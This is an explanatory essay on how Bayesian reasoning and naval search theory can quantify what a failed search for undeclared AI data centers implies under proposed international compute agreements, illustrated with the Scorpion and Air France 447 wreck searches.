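# How much a failed search for hidden AI data centers should lower the probability that one exists

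## What does a search that finds nothing tell you?

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house specialised chips, wired together to train and run AI models, with their power supply and cooling. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit this kind of computing, because they fear that the most advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. Under such an agreement, a state would declare its data centers and open them to inspection. Even if every declared site passes, the state may still be running another that it never declared. Inspectors, satellites and intelligence services can look for a hidden site, but quite often they will find nothing. With probability theory and values for a few quantities, we can work out fairly exactly how much that result should lower the probability that a hidden site exists.

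The proposals rely on computing hardware partly because it is physical, so states can place verifiable controls on it more easily than on data or algorithms (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*). It also comes from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips through the supply chain over trying to detect secret data centers, although it recommends that monitoring cover both.

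Tracking works best for chips that have not been made yet. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced so far, open sources trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, so someone also has to look for hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this search as a separate task from checking what happens inside known data centers, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it a critical challenge for any agreement that restricts frontier AI.

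No agreement that limits AI computing appears to be in force as of early December 2026, so for now hidden data centers are a problem for the people who design such agreements. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In November the two countries also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but they did not put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact, covering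 human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse, but none of them caps computing.

### Bayes' rule for a null result

The following hypothetical case shows the arithmetic, and all its figures are illustrative. A state has signed an agreement but may be hiding a single data center of 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and analysts use it to compare clusters built from different chips. The site would draw about 100 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would be an undeclared facility, meaning one that the agreement requires the state to report but that the state has not reported. Before anyone searches, analysts put the probability that it exists at 10%. This is the prior probability, written p. Such a number is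 difficult to estimate, and here it is an assumption.

A null result means that the search found no undeclared facility. Either the state is hiding nothing, or it is hiding a facility that the search missed. To weigh these two explanations, we need the detection probability, d, which is the probability that the search finds a facility of a stated size if one exists. The miss probability, β, is 1 − d. We also need the false-alarm probability, α, which is the probability that the search reports a facility when there is none.

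Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of an observation. Take the probability of each hypothesis before the observation and multiply it by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. For the hypothesis that a facility exists, the product is p × β. For the hypothesis that none exists, it is (1 − p) × (1 − α), since a search of an innocent state comes back clean unless it raises a false alarm. Dividing the first product by the second gives the rule in its odds form:

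posterior odds = prior odds × β / (1 − α)

Odds are the probability that the facility exists divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The posterior odds convert back into the posterior probability, which is the probability that a hidden facility exists given the search result. The fraction β/(1 − α) is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a null result if a facility exists divided by the probability of a null result if none exists. The null result leaves the odds unchanged if this ratio is 1 and brings them close to zero if the ratio is near zero.

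If false alarms are rare, or if inspectors follow up each one until they have explained it, then 1 − α is close to 1 and the likelihood ratio is close to β. The posterior odds are then approximately the prior odds multiplied by the chance that the search would have missed. For a search with a detection probability of 80%, the posterior odds are 1/9 × 0.2, or 1 to 45, which is a probability of 2.2%. A false-alarm probability of 10% would raise this only to 2.4%. The table gives the same calculation for a weak search and a very strong one.

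| Detection probability (d) | Miss probability (β) | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 7 to 90 | 7.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 1 to 900 | 0.1% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%, no unresolved false alarms.*

Suppose 1,000 states are in this position and 100 of them are hiding a facility. A search with a detection probability of 80% exposes 80 of the 100 and misses 20. That leaves 920 states with a clean result, of which 20, or 2.2%, have a hidden facility. A null result can feel like an anticlimax because it was likely from the start, at 92%, and a likely result cannot change the probability much. In this example it can lower the probability by at most 10 percentage points, whereas a confirmed find would raise it by 90.

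The odds form also separates the quality of the search from what people believed before it. Suppose a suspicious government starts at 50% and a trusting one at 1%. If both accept that the search would have had an 80% chance of finding a hidden data center, both should divide their odds by five. The suspicious government ends at 16.7% and the trusting one at 0.2%. They still disagree about how likely a hidden data center is, but they have no reason to disagree about how much the search should lower the odds. A government's residual probability is the probability it is left with after counting every null result.

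### Absence of evidence

A null result leaves the odds unchanged only when β equals 1 − α, meaning the search is no more likely to report a facility where one exists than where none does. If false alarms are resolved, this happens only when the detection probability is zero, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds only for a search that had no chance of finding a facility. At any higher detection probability, finding nothing is some evidence that no facility exists, though its strength varies.

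The saying is nearly right for a poor search. In the running example, a failed search with a 1% detection probability lowers the probability of a hidden data center from 10% to 9.9%. Similarly, if no one has examined a state, the lack of reports of a hidden data center there means little, because nobody was in a position to make one. But the saying is wrong for a search with an 80% detection probability, because finding nothing then lowers the probability by more than three quarters.

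People who quote the saying often mean instead that a null result is not proof, which is correct. The posterior probability reaches zero only if the search could not possibly have missed, and no real search meets that standard. Solving the formula for the detection probability shows how thorough a search must be to reach a chosen level of doubt. In the running case, lowering the probability from 10% to 5% requires a detection probability of about 53%, and lowering it from 10% to 1% requires about 91%.

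Most disputes about a null result are therefore disputes about d, the detection probability. Someone who responds to a clean search by insisting that the facility must be well hidden is claiming that d was low. That may be true, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out when a state actively conceals them. But the claim needs evidence, and it should have been just as true before the search. An analyst who put d at 80% beforehand cannot cut it to 10% just because the search found nothing.

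### Size, territory and period

One search has many detection probabilities, not the single number used so far, because its chance of success depends on what is hidden, where and when.

How much a failed search should lower the probability depends most on the size of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings when seen from above. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large water-cooled plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the usual equipment is similar to that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and at 100 the whole installation fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. The success rate of real searches at each size has to be measured, but for illustration, suppose the search in the running case has an 80% chance of finding a facility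 of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 40% chance of finding one of 10,000 and a 2% chance of finding one of 1,000. If the prior probability is 10% in each case, finding nothing lowers it to 2.2% for the largest size, 6.3% for the middle one and 9.8% for the smallest. These differences are lost if a report states only that the search found no data center.

Searching only part of the country has a similar effect. Suppose the searchers covered 60% of the country, had an 80% chance of finding a facility if it was in that area, and the facility was equally likely to be anywhere. The overall detection probability is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and the posterior probability is 5.5% rather than 2.2%. Most of that 5.5% is the probability that a facility is in the unsearched area. This probability has risen slightly, from 4.0% to 4.2%, because the search made it less likely that a facility is in the searched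 area.

It also matters whether the claim is about a territory or a state, because even a thorough search of a country would not detect computing power that the state uses abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

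The period a search covers is perhaps the easiest of the three to forget. A satellite image taken in March can't show a site where construction began in May. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI computing as the use of thousands of chips for multiple months, so a violation could begin and end between two searches a year apart. How fast a null result goes out of date depends on the rest of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if controls on new chips work perfectly, detection is needed only when the agreement begins, because no further chips can reach a hidden site. If some chips get past the controls, the prior probability of a hidden site starts to rise again as soon as the search ends.

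A usable statement therefore has to name all three. In the running case, it might read, "Between January and June, the search had an 80% chance of finding an operating facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents anywhere in the country, and it found none." Without this information, there is no single value of d to put into the formula.

### "We found nothing" and "nothing is there"

Much confusion comes from treating "we found nothing" as if it meant "nothing is there." A search can find nothing whether it was excellent or worthless, so the result by itself supports no conclusion about the country. No search of a large territory comes close to showing that nothing is there, because that claim covers every undeclared installation, down to a shipping container. The probability of detecting the smallest sites is near zero, so failing to find one barely changes the probability that one exists.

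The claim an agreement needs is that no hidden data center is large enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten set a similar test for detection, which succeeds when no facility above the agreement's threshold is unknown. A search can support this claim, and Bayes' rule can give its probability. In the running case, if a search with an 80% chance of detecting a hidden facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents finds nothing, the probability that no such facility exists is 97.8%.

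"Large enough to matter" has to be a number, and the proposals do not agree on one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that only four set thresholds. The strict limits on the computation used to train a model range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Two proposals also prohibit computing above 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, respectively. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so these limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Another proposal would require monitoring from 16 H100s upward. The facility in the running case is right at the most permissive of these limits, so a search designed to find it would offer very little assurance under the strictest.

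An agreement would also have to lower its computing limits over time to keep covering the same danger, because better algorithms reduce the amount of computing that a dangerous capability requires. A state's hidden data center that was once too small to matter could then become large enough to matter without any added chips. If an earlier search had looked only for much bigger sites, its failure to find anything would be almost no evidence against such a data center.

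## How are detection probabilities computed, and where should search effort go?

The calculations so far took the detection probability as given. Search theory can be used to compute it from the quality of the sensor, the size of the territory and the amount of searching. The mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group founded the field during the Second World War to find enemy submarines more efficiently. They had established many of its basic concepts by the spring of 1942, according to Richardson in *Search Theory*. The U.S. Coast Guard based its first search and rescue manual on Koopman's work in 1957, and its planning software is still based on the same theory.

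### Sweep width and coverage

Koopman measured a sensor's power by its sweep width, W, which is the width of the strip in which a perfect sensor would find as many objects as the real sensor finds. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003) illustrates this with people searching on foot. One team finds every object within 50 feet on either side of its path and none beyond that, so its strip is 100 feet wide. Another team finds half the objects within 100 feet on either side and none beyond that, so its strip is 200 feet wide. Both teams find the same number of objects per mile, so both have a sweep width of 100 feet.

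Sweep width is therefore different from maximum range. A small, bright object may be visible from far away in good conditions and still be harder to find on average than a large, dull one. Each value of W applies only to one kind of sensor, object and set of conditions. For the same satellite, W should be larger for a data center of 100,000 H100-equivalents than for one of 1,000.

W can't be measured during a real search, because nobody knows how many objects the searchers missed, so planners need experiments in which they know where the objects are. By 2003 the Coast Guard had run such experiments for more than twenty years and had published tables of sweep widths for different conditions at sea. Searchers on land had much weaker data. Cooper and colleagues criticize an influential 1974 experiment in the forests of Washington State because it lumped together very different kinds of objects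 and analyzed the results by the distance between searchers instead of the relevant distance, from searcher to object. To avoid the same mistakes, a trial with hidden data centers would have to record every find and every miss, separately for each size of facility.

A sensor that travels a distance L effectively sweeps an area of W × L. Coverage is this area divided by the territory's area, A, or WL/A. At a coverage of 1, the area effectively swept equals the area of the territory, but the searchers may have crossed some places several times and others not at all.

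### Random and systematic search

How much coverage is worth depends on how well the searchers avoid going over the same ground. Suppose they move at random through a large territory and the object is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Divide their track into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so the probability that it misses the object is 1 − WL/(nA). The object stays hidden only if all n pieces miss it, which has a probability of (1 − WL/(nA))^n. As the pieces become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−WL/A). The detection probability for a random search is therefore

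d = 1 − exp(−WL/A)

This is the most common detection function, a formula that gives the detection probability at a place based on the search effort spent there. In a perfectly systematic search, by contrast, the sensor moves along adjoining strips that never overlap and finds everything inside them. Its detection probability is WL/A until the strips fill the territory, and 100% after that.

| Coverage (WL/A) | d, random search | d, systematic search | Posterior probability, random search | Posterior probability, systematic search |
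|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 0.6% | 0% |

*Illustrative posterior probabilities for the running case: prior probability 10%, no unresolved false alarms.*

The gap is widest at coverage 1, where the detection probability is 63% for a random search and 100% for a systematic one. Kronz (1971), in *Effects of the Response Process in Search Models with False Detections*, attributes this to systematic searchers never returning to ground where they have found nothing, whereas random searchers make no use of that information. Real searches usually fall between the two. Sensors miss things even on a systematic path, which lowers the detection probability toward the random formula's value. Kronz argues that this formula should be a lower limit as long as the object cannot evade the sensor, so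 it gives a cautious estimate for a building, which cannot move.

The formula also seems to work outside the conditions that Koopman assumed. In a 1968 experiment that Kronz describes, experienced soldiers stood still and looked for a tank near Fort Knox, Kentucky. Their detection times agreed well with the random-search formula, although the rate of detection varied widely with the background and the distance. Cooper and colleagues recommend the formula for searches on land even when the searchers walk in straight, evenly spaced lines, because uneven ground and vegetation make detection partly random.

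Under this formula the miss probability is exp(−WL/A), so Bayes' rule for a null result becomes very simple:

posterior odds = prior odds × exp(−WL/A)

The coverage of several searches can be added together. Two random searches at coverage 1 are equivalent to one at coverage 2, so together they have an 86% chance of detecting a data center that exists, rather than the 126% given by adding their detection probabilities. In the running case, a failed search needs a coverage of about 0.75 to lower the probability that a hidden data center exists from 10% to 5%, and about 2.4 to lower it to 1%. This arithmetic holds only if each new stretch of searching has the same chance of success as the last, regardless of earlier failures. Disguise can break this condition, because analysts who mistook a data center for an ordinary building once may do so again.

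### Satellite images and site visits

A satellite camera photographs a strip of known width, but analysts may not recognize a data center that appears in the picture. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) separates detection, which is noticing that something is there, from recognition, which is working out that it is the object of the search. At sea, a radar echo may come from a lifeboat or from something else. On land, large buildings are easy to notice, and nearly all the difficulty is in recognizing which one is a data center. The equivalent of sweep width is therefore the width of the photographed strip multiplied by the share of photographed data centers that analysts recognize. In the same way, searchers who find half the objects in a 200-foot strip have a sweep width of 100 feet.

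Suppose a satellite photographs strips 10 kilometers wide, and analysts recognize 60% of the facilities of 100,000 H100-equivalents that appear in the images. The sweep width is then 6 kilometers. In a country of 600,000 square kilometers, 60,000 kilometers of strip is enough to photograph everything once and gives a coverage of 0.6. The detection probability is 60% if the strips fit together without gaps or overlaps, but only 45% if they lie at random, because some places then appear several times and others never. In the running case, a failed search lowers the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to 4.3% with the orderly strips and to 5.7% with the random ones.

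The recognition rate matters at least as much as the layout. If analysts recognize only 30% of such facilities, the orderly search has a detection probability of 30%, and the posterior probability is 7.2%. A statement that the satellite has imaged the whole country would be true at either recognition rate.

Analysts may also work through a list of buildings instead of scanning strips of land. Morse, who had directed Koopman's wartime group, gives a close parallel in *Search Theory* (1974) with the search for a book on disordered shelves. The detection function is 1 − exp(−ρt/N), where N is the number of books, t is the time spent and ρ is the number of books the searcher can effectively check per minute. In practice, ρ is between 100 and 200, after allowing for time lost on wrong books. At 150 books per minute, searching a case of 3,000 books for 20 minutes gives a coverage of 1 and leaves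 a 37% chance that the searcher has not found the book.

For data centers, N would be the number of large buildings that could hold one. Suppose there are 20,000, and analysts can check 50 per hour and always recognize a data center when they check one. After 400 hours of picking buildings at random, they would have a 63% chance of having found a data center hidden among them. If they ticked each building off a list, the same 400 hours would raise that chance to 100%. Record-keeping, which takes little effort, is therefore part of the difference between a random search and a systematic one.

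Inspectors who visit sites on the ground don't sweep a strip, so sweep width is replaced by q, the probability that one visit exposes the facility if it is at that site. If visits are independent, n visits to the site find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Pierce (1978) points out in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory* that this is the random-search formula in another form, with each visit contributing −ln(1 − q) units of effort. If q is 60%, a visit contributes 0.92 units. Repeated image passes follow the same formula, so planners can describe both methods with the detection function 1 − exp(−z), where z is the effort spent on a place in these units.

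### Where the next unit of effort should go

Searchers rarely consider all places equally likely, and their time is always limited. Koopman therefore asked how to divide a fixed amount of effort to maximize the probability of finding the object. Planners need a location map, which gives the probability that the object is in each region if it exists. They also need to know the detection function for each region and the total effort available. Lawrence Stone, who had advised on the 1968 search for the submarine Scorpion, extended Koopman's answer in *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975).

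The solution is to spend each small unit of effort where it adds most to the detection probability. If a region holds the facility with probability π and has already received effort z, the next small unit adds detection probability at a rate of π × exp(−z). This rate starts at π and falls as effort accumulates. The searchers begin in the region with the highest rate and stay there until its rate falls to that of the next-best region. They then divide their effort between the two regions so that the rates stay equal. The probability that the facility exists does not affect this plan, because it multiplies the rate in every region by the same factor.

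Suppose the facility in the running case, if it exists, is in the north of the country with probability 0.7 and in the south with probability 0.3. The detection function is 1 − exp(−z) in both regions, where z is the effort spent in that region, and the searchers have two units of effort. They start in the north, where effort initially raises the overall detection probability at a rate of 0.7 per unit, compared with 0.3 in the south. After ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 units, the rate in the north has fallen to 0.3. The searchers then divide the remaining 1.15 units equally, for totals of 1.42 in the north and 0.58 in the south.

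| Effort in north and south | d if the facility is in the north | d if it is in the south | Overall d | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 86.5% | 0% | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 and 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 3.9% |
| 1.42 and 0.58 | 75.9% | 43.8% | 66.3% | 3.6% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%, no unresolved false alarms. The overall d is the average of the two regional values, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3.*

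Searching only the likelier region is the worst of these plans, because the second unit of effort there adds much less than it would in the south. The optimal plan beats the equal split by only about three percentage points, because there are just two regions and their probabilities are fairly similar. The gain is larger with ten regions, one with a probability of 0.55 and nine with 0.05 each. Two units spread evenly over all ten give a detection probability of 18%, whereas the optimal plan spends both units in the likeliest region and reaches 48%. When the US Navy used computed and manual plans side by side to search for submarines in the 1970s, the detection probability was about twice as high with the computed plans, Stone recalls in INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017).

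The best division also depends on how much effort is available. With less than 0.85 units, the searchers in the example should search only the north. With ten units, they should put 5.42 into the north and 4.58 into the south, which is close to an equal split. Dividing effort in proportion to the probabilities happens to give nearly the best result with two units. With ten, it puts seven units into the north and three into the south, which raises the miss probability from 0.6% to 1.6%.

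If the optimal search with two units of effort finds nothing, the probability of a hidden facility in the running example falls from 10% to 3.6%. Before the search, the probability was 7% in the north and 3% in the south. Afterwards it is 1.8% in each, because the north was searched more heavily, so a third unit of effort should be split equally. Koopman showed that planners who update the location probabilities after each failed search and then allocate the next increment optimally end up with the same total effort in each region as if they had known the whole budget in advance. An inspectorate funded year by year therefore loses nothing by planning one year at a time, provided the location probabilities and detection functions stay valid.

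The even split after the failure follows from a general theorem that Pierce credits to Barker. With the detection function 1 − exp(−z), the plan that maximizes the detection probability also leaves the remaining probability as spread out as possible across the map if the search fails. When a well-planned search finds nothing, analysts have less reason to believe that a facility exists, but they have the least possible guidance about where to look next. If they had searched only the north, the remaining 4.2% would have been split into 1.0% in the north and 3.2% in the south, and the south would have been the obvious place to search next.

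Koopman's rule has two practical limits. First, it requires diminishing returns from the start. If inspectors must spend several days at a site before they have any chance of finding something, the first day adds nothing, and an inspectorate that looks only one day ahead would never begin. Kronz gives an example in which one of two locations is best for a short search, but planners with slightly more time should spend all of it on the other. Second, Koopman assumed that searchers could divide effort as finely as they like and move it instantly. In practice, a satellite photographs whole strips, including land where a data center is very unlikely, and inspectors need time to travel. Finding the best route under these constraints is much harder, so Cooper and colleagues use the ideal division to guide planning rather than as an exact schedule.

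### Searching in boxes

An inspection team either visits a site or does not, so inspection effort cannot be divided finely among sites. The statistician David Blackwell solved this version of the problem, in which an object lies in one of several boxes and each look may miss it. For each box, the searcher multiplies the current probability that it holds the object by the probability that one look would find it there, then divides by the cost of a look. The searcher looks in the box with the highest result and, if the look fails, lowers that box's probability and calculates again. Following this rule minimizes the expected cost of finding the object.

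Suppose the facility in the running case, if it exists, must be at one of three sites, and every visit costs the same. The figures are again illustrative.

| Site | Probability that the facility is there, if it exists | Chance that one visit exposes it | Gain from the first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 16% |

Although A is the more likely location, the inspectors should begin at B because a visit to A is much less reliable. They should then visit A, C, and A again. The second visit to A offers a gain of 12.5%, compared with 3.2% for a second visit to C and 2.7% for a second visit to B. The four visits together have a detection probability of 80.5%, and if they all fail, the probability of a hidden data center in the running case falls from 10% to 2.1%. If a visit to C cost twice as much as the others, its gain per unit of cost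 would be only 8%, and the inspectors should return to A before visiting C.

When every look takes the same effort, the search plan with the lowest expected number of looks also has the highest detection probability after any given number of looks. Kronz reports that Pollock proved this for two possible locations and Chew for any number. Inspectors can therefore follow the same order of visits whether or not they expect the state to cut the inspection short.

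### When the location map is wrong

All these results depend on the location map, which is a matter of judgment. Stone recalls that Koopman objected to subjective probabilities, but Stone considers the theory hard to apply without them. Rescue planners typically sort their evidence into scenarios, draw a map for each one and average the maps, weighting each by how much they trust its scenario. For a hidden data center, the scenarios might be that the state has converted an old factory, built a new site or expanded a military base. Analysts would have far fewer past cases to guide the weights than rescuers have for lost hikers.

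*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) distinguishes between subjective and true detection probability. The subjective probability is the average over the analysts' map, while the true probability depends only on the detection function and the effort spent where the object actually is. In the example with two regions, the subjective probability is 66.3%, but the true probability is 75.9% if the facility is in the north and 43.8% if it is in the south.

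*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) shows that the two probabilities always agree when analysts consider every region equally likely and detection is equally difficult everywhere. The optimal plan is then to search all regions equally, as in the second row of the table, where the detection probability is 63.2% in both the north and the south. The equal split has a subjective detection probability three percentage points lower than the optimal plan for the unequal map, but its result doesn't depend on whether the analysts judged the regions correctly. This is especially valuable if the state can guess where the searchers will look.

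The subjective value is still the right one to use in Bayes' rule. Nobody knows the true location, so the probability of a null result, given that a facility exists, must be averaged over the possible locations. But the average is only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to those locations. Suppose the analysts had reversed the probabilities for the two regions, and the evidence, properly weighed, put the facility in the south with probability 0.7. The same search, with 1.42 units of effort in the north and 0.58 in the south, would then have a detection probability of 53.4%, not 66.3%. The probability that a facility exists in the running case would fall to 4.9% instead of 3.6%.

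More effort reduces this error. Hong proves that the subjective and true detection probabilities of an optimal plan both approach 100% as the search continues. With six units of effort instead of two, the subjective probability in the example is 95.4%, and the true probability is 96.7% in the north and 92.4% in the south. But the proof assumes the object is somewhere on the map. If there is a 25% chance that the facility is somewhere the analysts left off the map, the detection probability can never exceed 75%, however long they search. The probability in the running case then cannot fall below 2.7%, even if the subjective detection probability is close to 100%.

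Better planning cannot remove the problem. Hong shows that, under mild conditions, for any map there is another whose optimal plan has a higher true detection probability at every moment. In the two-region example, if the facility is in the north, moving any effort there from the south raises the true detection probability, up to 86.5% when both units are in the north, and the reverse holds if it is in the south. The searchers would have to know where the facility is to choose the plan with the highest true detection probability, so Hong argues in the later paper that the problem has no solution.

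Disagreement among analysts raises the same difficulty. Suppose one analyst puts the probability that the facility is in the north at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.3. They can average their probability maps and plan the search from the result, or each can plan a search and they can average the plans. Hong shows that averaging the plans sometimes gives the higher true detection probability. In this example, with two units of effort, averaging the plans gives 72.4% rather than 70.0% if the facility is in the north, but 50.9% rather than 54.9% if it is in the south. Hong's result is therefore a reason to compare the two methods, but not to prefer averaged plans in general.

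Searchers can at least keep their measurements separate from their guesses about location. The regional values of 75.9% and 43.8% depend only on the effort and the detection function, so governments that disagree about where a data center is likely to be can still accept both. A government that considers the south more likely can apply its own weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and get 53.4%. It cannot make that correction if the searchers publish only the overall figure of 66.3%.

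## What have failed searches for lost submarines and aircraft taught?

Searches for wrecks on the ocean floor are among the best-documented uses of search theory. The US Navy searched for months before finding the submarine USS Scorpion. French investigators took almost two years to find Air France flight 447, and nobody has yet found Malaysia Airlines flight MH370. In each case, analysts had to decide how much weight to give a failed search, and in the first two, the discovery of the wreck showed how good their judgment had been.

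### USS Scorpion, 1968

The nuclear submarine Scorpion disappeared in May 1968. John Craven, who led the analysis for the search, and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described ways it might have sunk. The analyst Henry Richardson turned their accounts into a probability map. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) reports that the map combined nine scenarios, each weighted by its credibility. People other than Richardson supplied both the scenarios and the weights.

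Richardson combined the scenarios by Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates probabilities from many randomized runs. In outline, each run of such a simulation picks a scenario with a probability equal to its weight, then draws a value for whatever the scenario leaves uncertain, such as a position or a course. The share of runs that place the wreck in a grid cell is the probability that it is there.

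During the search, analysts frequently recalculated a "local effectiveness probability" for each cell, which is the chance that the search so far would have found the wreck if it were there. They weighted these values by the original map and added them up to get the "search effectiveness probability," or the detection probability of the whole operation. Analysts had already used both measures in the search for a hydrogen bomb that fell into the Mediterranean in 1966. Because the wreck had to be somewhere, Bayes' rule gives each cell's new probability as

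new probability = original probability × (1 − local effectiveness) / (1 − search effectiveness)

Suppose a search had a 30% chance of finding the wreck but failed. If a map cell had a 20% probability of containing the wreck, and the search had a 50% chance of detecting it there, that cell's probability falls to 14.3%. An unsearched cell that started at 5% rises to 7.1%. Richardson, Stone and colleagues (2003), in *Early maritime applications of particle filtering*, describe this as "negative information," which lowers the probability where searchers have looked and raises it where they have not. In the Scorpion search, the updated map was the basis for recommending where to look next.

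The searchers found the wreck in October, within 260 yards of the cell with the highest probability on the original map. One success does not prove that all nine weights were right, but the map was clearly not the main obstacle. Stone, who spent seven weeks on the search ship, recalls in INFORMS's *Search Theory* that the sensors were poor, especially the sonar, and that the crew had trouble navigating the sled that carried the sensors. Only the camera worked well, and its range was short.

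With equipment like this, a cell should keep much of its probability after a failed pass. An analyst who ruled out every cell the sled had visited might have ruled out the one containing the wreck.

### Air France 447, 2009 to 2011

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, calculated from the aircraft's automatic messages that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) gives the area of this circle as more than 17,000 square kilometers. Searchers found no floating debris until the sixth day, and by then it had drifted far from the wreck.

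The aircraft's two flight recorders each had a beacon designed to send out a sound signal on contact with water. From June 10 to July 10, 2009, two ships towed US Navy listening devices along the planned flight path but detected neither beacon.

The BEA later asked analysts from the American company Metron to calculate how strongly this silence suggested that the wreckage lay outside the searched area. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation. The analysts gave the listening devices a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 meters of a ship's track. The physics suggested a chance at least this high, but they capped all their sensor estimates at 90% because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They put the probability that a single beacon had survived the crash at 80%.

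The chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons depended on whether they were likely to fail together. It was 92% if each beacon survived or failed independently, and 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, if they were mounted so close together that either both survived or both failed. The analysts gave the first case a weight of 25% and the second 75%, for an overall detection probability of 77%.

This was a skeptical estimate at the time. *In Search of AF 447* (Stone, 2011) says that data from past crashes showed the beacons to be highly reliable and the failure of both to be very unlikely. The Metron figures imply a 16% chance that both had failed. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues) puts the detection probability of the acoustic search over the whole map at 41%, so the probability of silence was 59%. Dead beacons would have made silence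 certain, so by Bayes' rule the silence should have raised the chance that both were dead from 16% to 0.16/0.59, or roughly 27%.

The assumption about the beacons strongly affected the map. The table shows this for a simplified case in which half the probability starts within range of the ships' tracks.

| Assumption about the beacons | Chance of hearing one within range | Probability left near the tracks after silence |
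|---|---|---|
| One is certainly working | 90% | 9% |
| Both may have failed (Metron's estimate) | 77% | 19% |
| Both have certainly failed | 0% | 50% |

*Illustrative figures, except for the chances of hearing a beacon in the first two rows.*

In August 2009, a French ship towed a sonar over an area south of the last known position, which the BEA chose partly because nobody had searched it before, but found nothing. A group of oceanographers then traced the debris and bodies backward along the estimated currents to where the aircraft might have hit the water. They drew a rectangle of about 3,000 square kilometers north and west of the last known position and gave it a 95% chance of containing the wreck. In April and May 2010, sonar teams searched the rectangle and a larger area around it and also found nothing.

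*Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, by Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues, explains what went wrong with their search rectangle. On the first two days after the crash, the nearest drifting buoys were at least 100 kilometers from the plane's last known position, so the currents there were poorly known. After five days of drift, their models' errors ranged from 35 to 100 kilometers. When they rechecked the sonar images in the fall of 2010, the images were so good that they decided their best estimates of the crash site were probably wrong.

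That conclusion does not follow from the stated 95%. If the rectangle had a 95% chance of containing the wreck and the sonar had a 90% chance of finding it there, the probability that the wreck was in the rectangle would still have been 66% after the search failed. To give up on the rectangle, the group had to believe that the sonar was more than 90% likely to find a wreck there, or doubt the 95% from their own map.

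Metron's analysts spread the probability more widely. They gave a weight of 35% to a map that treated every point in the 40-mile circle as equally likely, and 35% to a map based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control. All nine aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The analysts gave the remaining 30% to the backward-drift calculation because the currents were so uncertain. They represented the combined map by 75,000 random points. For each failed search, they reduced the weight of every point according to the chance that the search would have found a wreck there.

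They also doubted the air search of the first six days. By their calculations, aircraft should probably have spotted debris sooner, so they assumed a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for an unknown reason. Without that assumption, the failed air search would have lowered the probability they gave to places where the debris may have been floating all along.

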